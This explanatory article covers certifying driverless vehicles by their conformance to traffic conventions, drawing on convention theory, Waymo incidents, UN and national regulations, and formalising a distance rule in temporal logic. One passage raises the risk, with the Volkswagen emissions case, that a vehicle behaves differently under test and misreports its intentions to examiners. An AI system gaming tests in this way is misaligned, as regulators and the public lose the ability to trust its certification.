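# Certifying autonomous systems by their conformance to human conventions

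## What it means to certify a machine by its conformance to human conventions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without a person supervising each one. Many such systems work among people who already follow shared rules, as driverless cars do on public roads, drones do in airspace that pilots also use, and trading programs do in markets. Makers often seek permission to operate these systems by showing that the systems follow the same rules as the people around them. Driverless cars show most clearly how well this approach works, because they deal with human rules in public every day.

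On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Drivers there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and cars then go in the order they arrived. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, follow the same rule, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested a confirmation check before moving. With so many signals out, the requests piled up, the answers came late, and waiting cars added to the jams. Waymo paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

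The waiting cars had kept the part of the rule about stopping. The people behind them also needed the part about going.

A company whose machine keeps human rules can win approval without trust, or trust without approval. Approval is a decision that an authority can grant, limit or withdraw, while trust depends on whether passengers, and bystanders who never chose to ride, believe the machine will behave acceptably. After the outage, Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, was worried about the scale of the disruption. A commentary from Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, complained that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about the jams and about earlier incidents, including failures to stop for school buses. Such openness matters for trust whether or not a permit requires it.

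### What a convention is

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account in a 1969 book, *Convention*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in how a group behaves in some recurring situation is a convention when these conditions hold:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
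- everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform;
- there is some other regularity, incompatible with this one, that everyone would prefer to see followed if at least all but one followed it.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions. The final condition makes a convention arbitrary, in the sense that the group could have settled on something else.

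In the smallest example, two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. *Convention for One*, a 2026 philosophy paper, uses this game, in which each driver gets 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not.

| | Other driver keeps right | Other driver keeps left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **You keep right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a newcomer joins a population in which a share *p* of drivers keep right. Keeping right earns the newcomer 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is *p*. The expected payoff from keeping left is 1 − *p*. The newcomer should therefore keep right whenever *p* is greater than one half. If nine drivers in ten keep right, the expected payoff is 0.9 for keeping right and 0.1 for keeping left. This is true whichever side the newcomer thinks is better, and whether the newcomer is a person or a machine.

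The basic case for conformance in mixed traffic is that the first driverless cars in a city are a small minority. Human drivers therefore determine the value of *p*, and a car that followed its own scheme would only be a hazard, even if the scheme were cleverer.

The same arithmetic shows that conforming can be a driver's best choice even when the convention is not the best one available. Suppose that keeping left were the better arrangement and paid each driver 2 when both did it. Keeping right still earns *p*, and keeping left now earns 2(1 − *p*), so the newcomer should keep right as long as *p* exceeds two thirds. If *p* is 0.9, keeping right earns 0.9 and keeping left earns 0.2. No driver gains by switching alone, even though all would gain by switching together. The payoff table also covers only drivers, so it omits any harm the convention does to pedestrians. Proof that a machine conforms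 is therefore evidence that it fits in with what others do, but whether they ought to do it needs a separate argument.

### Coordination, right of way and conduct

Which side of the road to drive on is a *coordination rule*. Every driver wants to use the same side as everyone else and gains nothing by breaking the rule, so a manufacturer has no motive to build a car that would.

*Right-of-way rules* settle who yields, so the parties must do different things. *Convention for One* (2026) calls this a complementary game, as opposed to a matching one. The parties' interests also diverge a little. Suppose going first is worth 2, yielding is worth 1, and both drivers get 0 if both go or both wait. Each driver would rather go first, but would rather yield than have no settlement. A traffic light solves the problem by giving both drivers a common signal, and neither gains by ignoring it while the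 other obeys. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses traffic signals to illustrate it. When the light fails, as in the San Francisco outage, order of arrival takes its place. That works too, but while a camera can read a traffic light, drivers have to establish the order of arrival by watching one another.

*Conduct rules* forbid actions that would benefit whoever takes them. One example is a market rule against deceptive orders, which a trader places to mislead others and intends to cancel. The payoffs resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma. Two honest traders get 2 each, but one who deceives an honest trader gets 3. Lewis's definition does not cover such rules, because obeying them is not each party's best reply to the others' obedience. The economist Robert Sugden argued that they can still arise as conventions among people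 who deal with each other repeatedly. Otherwise they need penalties. Tuning a trading program for profit pushes it towards the forbidden action, whereas a car gains nothing by driving on the wrong side of the road. An examiner should therefore want stronger evidence that a machine conforms to a conduct rule.

Any of these rules can exist in written law, in practice, or in both with different content. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, went through all 307 rules of the British Highway Code by hand to build a program that advises a car on what the code requires. The code distinguishes what a driver "must" do, which has legal backing, from what a driver "should" do, which does not. It also permits things that hardly anyone does. Rule 113, for example, allows a driver to leave the headlights off at night on a road with street lighting.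 A driverless car that did this would be lawful but would probably alarm other road users. A claim that a machine "follows the rules" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether it means the written rules or the ones people follow in practice.

### The forms that certification takes

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations. The definition must be broader for vehicles, because in some countries the manufacturer certifies them.

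The European Union and Japan use *type approval*, in which an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone may sell the vehicle. The United States uses *self-certification*, in which the maker declares that the vehicle meets federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration intervenes later, through investigations and recalls, if the declaration proves wrong or a defect appears. An *operating permit* covers the service rather than the design. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless taxis and can narrow them at short notice.

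On 11 November 2026, California changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from freeways (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The grounds were that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nine days later, Waymo issued two recalls (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*), which applied to all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Conduct on the road therefore had consequences under both the state permit and the federal recall system, and the cars' record on ordinary roads did not prevent them.

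A *safety case* is a document that the maker writes and an authority can examine. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. A safety case can support a type approval or a permit. Conformance to traffic law would normally be one part of it, alongside matters such as the audited safety management and the competent-driver benchmark in the United Nations driving rules that UN News (2026) reported in June.

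None of these forms naturally suited a machine that drives. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a driverless car needs a licence both as a vehicle and as a driver, and that the two traditionally have different requirements. Vehicle standards set tolerances for a known context, as in a braking test. A driving test checks knowledge of the rules and performance on a short drive, on the assumption that a person who passes has the ordinary human abilities that the rest of driving requires. A human decides whether a road is suitable for cruise control, but a driverless car has to make that kind of decision itself, and passing a human driving test is weak evidence that it can. London and Danks favour approval in stages, as with new medicines, beginning with simulation and controlled trials, followed by closely monitored use on real roads and then a longer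 period of confirmation.

### Predictability and legibility

Conformance is appealing largely because of the idea that people can understand a machine that behaves as they do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties within this idea. Motion is *predictable* when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly from the motion.

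*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) quantifies these definitions. Its predictability score is (1/N) log P(path | goal, context), the average log-probability per step of the whole path, given the true goal and the context, where N is the number of steps. Legibility at a given moment is P(goal | motion so far, context), the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal. The legibility score for a whole path gives more weight to early moments, so a path scores higher if it makes the goal clear early.

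The more predictable behavior can be the less clear signal of intent, as an invented example shows. A pedestrian waiting at a crossing thinks an approaching car is equally likely to yield or drive on. Suppose that drivers who mean to yield brake smoothly 70% of the time and brake early and hard 30% of the time. Of those who mean to drive on, 35% also slow smoothly, for other reasons, and only 1% brake early and hard. Smooth braking is the more predictable way to yield, but it raises the pedestrian's confidence that the car will yield to only 67% (0.70 out of 0.70 + 0.35). Early, hard braking is less common but raises it to 97%. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed this kind of conflict.

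Conventions mostly make a machine predictable, by fixing what an observer who knows its goal will expect it to do. They do less to make it legible, so that an observer can infer its goal from what it does. A robotaxi stopped at a dark junction might have been yielding, waiting its turn, or waiting for an answer to its confirmation request, and these would have looked much the same from the next lane.

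### The arguments for conformance, and the gaps

The first argument in favour, made by Collenette and colleagues, is that human drivers will find it easier to anticipate a car that obeys the rules of the road. This argument is most convincing for coordination rules and least convincing where the written rules and actual practice have diverged, as with the headlights.

Authorities also don't need to devise a theory of good driving, because legislators have already written rules and revised them in public. An outside body can check behaviour against those rules without seeing the maker's source code. Collenette and colleagues suggest using a set of simulated scenarios as a "virtual driving test". But their scheme depends on the car reporting its beliefs and intentions truthfully. They acknowledge that this may fail in practice and cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved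 differently under test.

When a machine breaks a known rule, investigators have a place to start in assigning fault, but the breach seldom settles who is at fault. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it has calculated that this is the only way to avoid an accident. The same breach points to bad data in the first case and a design choice in the second, so investigators also need a record of why the machine acted. A rule can also protect the maker from blame if the machine causes harm while obeying the letter of the rule.

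The main objection is that conventions have gaps, which people fill by judgement. Hogan (2026), in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a Waymo on Highway 280 that tried to drive past a "traffic break", in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California and was confused on first meeting one, but slowed down anyway. Hogan concludes that driving is as much social behaviour as rule-following, full of waves, nods and glances.

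A defender of conformance can answer that more rules would solve the problem, and this seems right for part of it. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit ranking in the Highway Code, in which people directing traffic override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. So Waymo's cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals because they couldn't read a gesture and keep obeying it, as such rules require, not because a rule was missing. But Hogan also asks what the car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light is not an officer, and rules for these cases are harder to write. And sometimes the right action is to break a rule, as when a driver briefly crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

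Hogan expects makers to deal with such cases one recall at a time. Whether that can work depends on whether new situations eventually stop arising, which London and Danks list among the questions developers have yet to answer. Their example is a delivery truck. If it drives a few fixed routes, it will still meet closures and detours, but a finite list of rules might provide most of the case for approving it. If it can be sent to any address in a city, its maker must also show what it does when no rule on the list applies.

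## Find out how much conformance counts towards approval

Before applying for approval, the maker of a driverless delivery truck needs to find out from the law which rules the truck must obey and what else the company must prove. Countries differ on both. The best place to start is a pair of United Nations texts from June 2026, since, according to UN News, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all supported them.

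### Check what is in force

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for both texts on 24 June. UN Regulation No. 185 (document WP.29/2026/137) comes under a 1958 agreement that provides for countries to recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (document WP.29/2026/139) comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include countries without type approval, such as the United States. The driving requirements in the two texts correspond. For example, paragraph 6.1.2.5 of Regulation No. 185 matches paragraph 4.1.2.5 of Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

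Makers cannot yet get approval under either. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes Regulation No. 185 as a draft, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months, so the earliest it could be adopted is the end of January 2027. It does not bind members that object or give notice that they will not apply it.

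The global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement begins its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and tells the forum why if it cannot. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its regulations, though American officials may still use its ideas about good evidence.

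### Read the clause on traffic rules

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association of carmakers and their suppliers, quoted the main provisions of the draft in comments to the American government. An automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, "shall comply with traffic rules", and must do so "in accordance with the application of relevant law within the area of operation". The forum's experts made some late edits to Regulation No. 185. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an entry on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists renumbered paragraphs and changes to fallback and data recording, but no change to this clause.

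Traffic rules are written for drivers, and the clause applies them to the system. Similarly, under the amended Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an automated system meets the treaty's requirement for a driver only if it complies with the legal requirements for both vehicle design and operation, according to a United Nations explanatory note. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025) records a proposal by Chinese officials that automated systems follow the same rules as human drivers in the country of operation.

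The list of rules therefore comes from the place where the truck works, and a truck that crosses a border has two lists. The clause adds no exceptions of its own, so the truck may cross a solid line to get round an obstruction only if local law lets a driver do so. The words "the application of" might allow for how police and courts treat a rule in practice, but a maker would be unwise to rely on that reading without the authority's written agreement.

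American carmakers and officials disagree about how much such a clause should require. The Alliance supports it as a design objective but argues that it cannot work as a federal standard. Federal standards must be objective, so that a maker can determine whether its own vehicle complies, but state and city traffic laws often call for judgement. The Alliance also considers it impractical to regulate a different software version for every jurisdiction. AAMVA (2026), the association of the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, wanted the clause to require more, including regular software updates when local rules change, documents showing how the system handles regional differences, and a way for local authorities to tell operators about school zones and construction.

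The Alliance is right that a rule against driving too fast for the conditions has no number in it, so a test engineer cannot mark it pass or fail as written. But this argument is about which law should contain the duty, and the truck must obey state traffic law whatever the federal standard contains. The point about software versions is less convincing, because a system that drives in two states must handle two sets of rules anyway, and the Alliance itself says a maker's safety management should support collecting updated rules. An applicant can prepare for either outcome by keeping a register of the rules in each area of operation, with the date of the last check and the name of the person responsible.

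A guidance document is meant to help makers and authorities interpret the UN texts consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the May draft offers explanations and examples without adding obligations. The guidance can still change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group sent a revised version to the World Forum for its November meeting and that it may be adopted in March 2027.

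GlobalAutoRegs records a proposal relevant to the hand signals that Waymo's cars failed to handle. It would make clear that the system is always responsible for detecting people who direct traffic and for responding to them. It would also delete two examples in which remote staff step in, because negotiators are still discussing remote intervention. A maker that relies on remote staff to interpret a police officer's gestures should prepare an alternative.

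### Obeying every rule and still failing

Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation No. 185 prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic, so an over-cautious vehicle can fail. For example, a truck that stops in every uncertain situation may block a street without breaking any traffic rule.

The difficulty is that all driving affects other drivers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), British negotiators proposed clarifying in April that normal interaction is acceptable even when other road users have to adjust their speed. The examples are joining from an on-ramp, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at an unprotected turn, where a driver must cross oncoming traffic that no signal holds back.

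These examples still leave open how long a vehicle may wait, and the answer depends heavily on how cautious its maker has made it. Suppose, in an invented case, that oncoming cars arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and that the truck turns only when it sees a gap of at least *T* seconds. Its average wait is then

(e^(λ*T*) − λ*T* − 1) / λ seconds.

With one car every five seconds on average, λ is 0.2. A truck that accepts a gap of 6 seconds waits about 6 seconds on average, and one that requires 12 seconds waits about 38, though both obey the rule to yield. Doubling the safety margin makes the wait nearly seven times as long, and the difference would be larger on a busier road.

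The maker has to argue that its chosen margin is reasonable. A sensible start would be to measure how long careful human drivers wait at the same junctions, since the regulation already uses such a driver as its benchmark. The maker should also examine delays unrelated to traffic, like the queue of confirmation requests in San Francisco, because it would be hard to argue that a truck waiting for an answer from its own control room is engaged in normal interaction.

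### What the maker must prove besides obedience

The general requirement, as the Alliance quotes it, is that the system drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Obeying traffic rules is not enough to meet this requirement. If a ball rolls out from between parked cars, a careful driver slows down in case a child follows, even when no rule requires it and the car is well under the speed limit.

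The Alliance objects that the benchmark has no baseline and no method for showing equivalence. The draft guidance leaves both to the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver is a general comparator, and manufacturers should explain how they define and apply it, with allowance for national differences. They may use a model of a reference driver, compare behaviour more directly, or combine methods, and no method is presumed to be best. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), who study German regulation of automated driving, write that companies need enough legal certainty to develop vehicles, but that overregulation could put them at a disadvantage against other markets. Fixed metrics and checklists are one way to provide that certainty. The UN texts are mostly flexible instead, so two manufacturers could present quite different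 evidence for the same claim, and an authority will have to judge both.

The draft also states that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance calls this unachievable as an absolute requirement, because sensors can be obscured, other people behave unpredictably and vehicles need distance to stop. It prefers a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, which the draft treats as the general safety standard. An applicant should address both standards by analysing what the system would do in a collision it could not prevent and explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

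All this evidence goes into the safety case. According to Sidley, the maker must set out the system's safety objectives, identify hazards, explain how it has reduced them, and show that its testing covers the intended scope. This scope, called the *operational design domain*, is the roads, speed limits, weather, light and traffic in which the system is meant to work. For the delivery truck, the domain might be six routes in daylight, and the register of traffic rules would cover those routes.

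The company's *safety management system*, meaning its procedures for keeping the vehicle safe from development through to use on the road, must also undergo periodic internal and external audits. Once vehicles are in service, the company must monitor them, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to update its account of the hazards. The vehicle must record data that investigators can retrieve in a standard format.

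GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the World Forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The Alliance worries that testing could become open-ended because the draft does not specify how much validation is sufficient. A maker can reduce that risk by agreeing its scenarios and acceptance criteria with the authority before the main test programme begins.

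### The European Union, Britain and Germany

Makers can already seek type approval under European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which takes an approach similar to the UN's. According to one of its recitals, automated driving is so complex that performance tests need to be supplemented with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk to its occupants and other road users throughout its life.

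The regulation has come with a small-series limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type registered in the EU per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h.

This amendment shows unusually clearly how much weight an authority can give to traffic rules. Compliance with them is one of its seven groups of test scenarios. In one test, the car must give way to a vehicle driving past before it leaves a parking space. In another, the car and another vehicle reach a junction at about the same time. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing. Other groups cover collision avoidance and human override. Under a separate requirement, the system must avoid any negative effect on traffic flow.

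Rules that change at a border are harder to test. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to an EU draft because an audit might be the only check on whether a vehicle's system included another country's traffic rules. It wanted real driving in each country covered by the approval, and a physical test that the vehicle detects the border and adapts. This seems fair, because an audit can show that the maker has loaded the right rules, but only driving can show that the vehicle recognises the signs and road markings the rules apply to.

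Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes legality half of its test for self-driving, since a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally". The Act defines legal travel as travel with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so it does not require perfect obedience. Safety is judged with reference to a statement of safety principles, which ministers must write with the aim that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport called for evidence on those principles in June 2025 and planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027. An applicant needs the final statement before deciding what evidence to submit, because the Act itself does not define what is acceptably safe.

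German law requires stricter compliance and is more explicit about exceptions. Under the autonomous driving law of 2021, the vehicle itself must comply with the traffic rules for drivers. If it can continue only by breaking one, it must enter a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a *technical supervisor*, a person who monitors the vehicle remotely and can approve the manoeuvre. If a broken-down van blocks the lane beside a solid line, for example, the truck stops and the supervisor decides whether it may cross the line. The Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the vehicle's operating permit, and an authority of the federal state approves the area where it will run.

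Stopping for permission keeps a person answerable for the departure from convention. It also takes time, and if many vehicles needed permission at once, the supervisors could become a bottleneck, as Waymo's confirmation checks did in San Francisco.

### The United States

Federal self-certification concerns the vehicle more than its driving, because regulators wrote the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for cars with human drivers. For a truck without a steering wheel, the obstacle is likely to be an equipment rule. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) notes that commenters identified requirements for manual controls as a possible barrier to driverless vehicles. Bad driving can still lead to a federal recall, as it did for Waymo in November.

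The states decide whether a driverless vehicle may operate on their roads. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan et al., 2026) compares ten jurisdictions as of January 2026 and groups most of them by how much they require. Georgia and North Carolina require compliance with federal standards and state law, vehicle registration and insurance. Arizona and Washington add a plan for dealing with police, self-certification through an official channel, and reports after deployment. California, Texas, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia also require a permit or authorisation before operation.

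California has the most elaborate system. Its Department of Motor Vehicles grants separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, all tied to the operational design domain. A company that carries paying passengers also needs a permit from the Public Utilities Commission. California's 2018 deployment rules required the manufacturer to certify that the system was designed to obey the state's vehicle code and local traffic regulations, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. Under this exception, the software decides when safety justifies breaking a rule, a decision that German law leaves to the supervisor.

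Texas began to require authorisation for driverless vehicles on 1 September 2025, as their numbers and concerns about their safety grew. The operator must declare that its vehicles can obey state traffic law, meet federal standards, and reach a minimal-risk condition if the driving system fails. It must also fit a recording device and give the authorities a plan for emergency responders. Ahsan and colleagues found the law brief compared with California's, and noted that the state does not define an operational design domain and that cities may not add their own rules. Approval depends mostly on the operator's declarations, so an operator that has thoroughly tested its vehicles' compliance with traffic rules could file similar papers to one that has only asserted it.

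### Whether conformance is enough anywhere

| Regime | Must the vehicle obey traffic rules? | Who judges | What else is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Yes, those of the area of operation | Type-approval authority | Careful-driver benchmark, no unreasonable disruption, safety case, audited safety management, monitoring |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | National approval authority or its technical service | Safety documents, safety management system, other driving tests; a cap on numbers for most uses |
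| Britain | Yes, with an acceptably low risk of infractions | Secretary of State for Transport | An acceptably safe standard, judged with regard to the safety principles |
| Germany | Yes; the vehicle stops if it can continue only by a breach | Federal Motor Transport Authority; a state authority for the area | Technical supervisor, accident-avoidance system, approved operating area |
| United States, federal | No general duty | The maker; NHTSA acts afterwards | Vehicle safety standards, crash reports |
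| California | Yes | Department of Motor Vehicles; Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | Permits by phase, defined operating domain, reports |
| Texas | Yes, by declaration | Texas Department of Motor Vehicles | Recording device, insurance, emergency-response plan |
| Georgia and North Carolina | Yes, under general law | Nobody before operation | Federal standards, registration, insurance |

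Georgia and North Carolina come closest to accepting conformance as sufficient. A truck that meets the federal standards and obeys state law may drive there once it is registered and insured. But no official examines its driving first, and the maker never has to demonstrate that the truck can follow the rules. Ahsan and colleagues describe this authorisation as largely implicit. Wyoming goes further and only encourages operators to notify the authorities.

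No maker can win approval in any of these regimes just by proving to an authority that its vehicle follows traffic rules. Where an authority examines the vehicle before use, it also wants evidence about hazards, failures and the company's procedures. A maker planning to sell in several places would do best to build the full safety case once, since the evidence for Europe would easily cover what Texas requires, but not the reverse.

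### Approval that continues on the road

Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that European type approval, even with the full set of evidence, never resolves the uncertainty about how autonomous systems behave. No laboratory can fully verify behaviour that emerges from interaction with other people in open traffic. Regulators have responded by restricting where the system may drive, by testing its overall behaviour in scenarios instead of how its components work, and by moving much of the checking to public roads and to surveillance after sale. In Eriksson's view, this last step removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public the subjects of a continuing experiment.

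The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the new UN rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology. That description is hard to dispute. According to GlobalAutoRegs, negotiators already foresee at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

Trials beforehand cannot settle everything, so whether this is a fault depends on the alternative. London and Danks argued for staged approval by comparing autonomous systems with new medicines, but the comparison exposes a weakness, because patients in a drug trial have agreed to take part, unlike a cyclist beside a driverless truck. More traffic-rule tests would not answer that objection, since they cover only situations that someone has already thought of. Limiting the number of vehicles on the road does more, because it exposes fewer people to faults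 that are still being discovered. The European cap of 1,500 vehicles a year has that effect, and the Commission has chosen to relax it first for very low-speed driving in car parks. Before relaxing it for trucks on open roads, the Commission could require manufacturers to show how their capped fleets behaved in situations that nobody had tested.

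## Turn a written rule into a condition a computer can check

The maker of the delivery truck now has a register of the traffic rules on its routes. Before software can check a rule, someone has to restate it as a condition on things the truck can measure. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) pointed out in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that without this step, engineers can't build the rule into the software that plans the vehicle's path or monitor compliance with it during testing.

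In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain that lawmakers left traffic rules imprecise so that courts could decide cases on incomplete evidence. An autonomous vehicle records the traffic around it, so an examiner can hold the vehicle to a more exact version of the rules. The team, from the Technical University of Munich, translated German motorway rules by hand. They extracted each rule from its legal sources, restated it precisely in ordinary language, defined the facts it depends on, and combined those facts into a logical formula.

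The duty to keep a sufficient distance from the vehicle in front is a good example to use throughout the process, because every driver knows it and it contains no number.

### Choose the provision and settle its meaning

Section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation generally requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. It also restricts when a driver may brake, so Maierhofer and colleagues split it into two rules, one about distance and one about braking hard without a reason. They also consulted the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions, a legal commentary and lawyers. Restating the rules in ordinary language matters because it lets lawyers correct them, which they probably couldn't do with a formula.

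The word "generally" is hard to turn into a condition because it allows exceptions without listing them. A contribution to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) handles this by using one condition for satisfying the rule and another for violating it. To confirm that a driver satisfied the rule, the check applies it wherever it might apply. The check reports a violation only where the rule certainly applies, for instance to vehicles that are outside a convoy and travelling faster than 10 m/s. A car that follows closely in a slow queue therefore gets neither verdict, and a person has to review the case. This seems better than forcing a yes-or-no answer, since "generally" was meant to allow exceptions.

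Engineers at the University of Warwick propose a halfway form between legal prose and logic. Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, write each rule with the words IF, MUST and UNLESS. In that form the distance rule might read:

IF a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, the gap to it MUST be larger than the safe distance, UNLESS that vehicle has just cut in.

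Their wording also separates duties that a test can verify from those it cannot. "Make sure that" has to introduce something checkable, such as a gap, whereas no outside observer can confirm that a system has met a duty to "be aware that" visibility is poor. An applicant who sorts the register this way will find out early which entries need another kind of evidence.

### Derive the safe distance

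"Far enough to stop" still has to become a length. Suppose the follower travels at speed *v* and the leader at speed *u*, and the leader suddenly brakes. The follower carries on at *v* for a reaction time *t* and covers *vt*. It then brakes at a constant rate *b*, which takes *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so it covers another *v*²/2*b*. Meanwhile the leader, braking at rate *c*, moves forward *u*²/2*c* before it stops. The follower stops short of the leader if the original gap was larger than

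*vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the follower reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s², and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The follower then needs a gap of 30 + 75 − 56.25 = 48.75 m.

Many drivers learn a simpler rule, to stay two seconds behind, which gives 60 m at this speed. When both cars travel at the same speed, this rule is stricter up to 48 m/s. But it doesn't depend on the leader's speed. If the follower is travelling at 30 m/s and the leader at only 20 m/s, the leader needs just 25 m to stop, so the required gap rises to 80 m, while the two-second rule still gives 60 m.

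The result depends heavily on the braking that the engineer assumes. These are the gaps for two cars at 30 m/s with a 1-second reaction:

| Follower brakes at | Leader brakes at | Required gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48.75 m |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 60 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 86.25 m |

The formula also compares only where the two cars come to rest. That is enough if the leader brakes harder than the follower, as Maierhofer and colleagues assume, but otherwise the cars can collide while both are still moving. For example, if a follower at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² and a leader at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², comparing stopping positions gives a required gap of 6.25 m, ignoring reaction time. But after 2.5 seconds the follower has already gained 12.5 m on the leader. Reviewers should ask how such a check handles a loaded lorry with weak brakes as the vehicle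 ahead.

### Name the measurable facts and write the formula

The distance rule needs four facts about the vehicle under test and each vehicle near it. Maierhofer and colleagues define them geometrically:

- *SameLane*: the two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common.
- *Ahead*: the other vehicle's rear bumper is further along the road than the tested vehicle's front bumper.
- *SafeGap*: the distance between those bumpers is larger than the safe distance.
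- *CutIn*: the other vehicle straddles more than one lane, including the tested vehicle's, and is moving towards that lane.

Ordinary logic joins such facts with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ⇒ (if … then). Traffic rules also involve time, so the team used a form of *temporal logic*, which adds operators for when something is true. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at some later moment", P means "at the previous moment" and O means "at least once in the past". The form they used, metric temporal logic, can also put a time limit on an operator, so O≤3 means "at least once in the last three seconds".

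Without exceptions, the distance rule is

G( SameLane ∧ Ahead ⇒ SafeGap ).

In words, whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, the gap must be safe. This is unfair to a driver who kept a proper distance until someone swerved into it. The team therefore gives the follower three seconds from the start of a cut-in to restore the gap:

G( SameLane ∧ Ahead ∧ ¬O≤3( CutIn ∧ P ¬CutIn ) ⇒ SafeGap ).

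The inner bracket is true at the moment a cut-in begins, when the vehicle is cutting in but was not a moment before. The ¬O≤3 in front of it means that no cut-in began in the last three seconds. If one did, the "if" part is false and the formula places no requirement on the follower with respect to that vehicle.

The formula requires nothing of the following car during the three-second grace period, which may be too lenient. The follower could accelerate for 2.9 seconds towards the car that cut in, then brake hard, without breaking the rule until the three seconds were over. The plain-language version requires the driver to recover the distance within that time, and a careful driver would start at once. A stricter formula could also forbid the follower from accelerating during the grace period.

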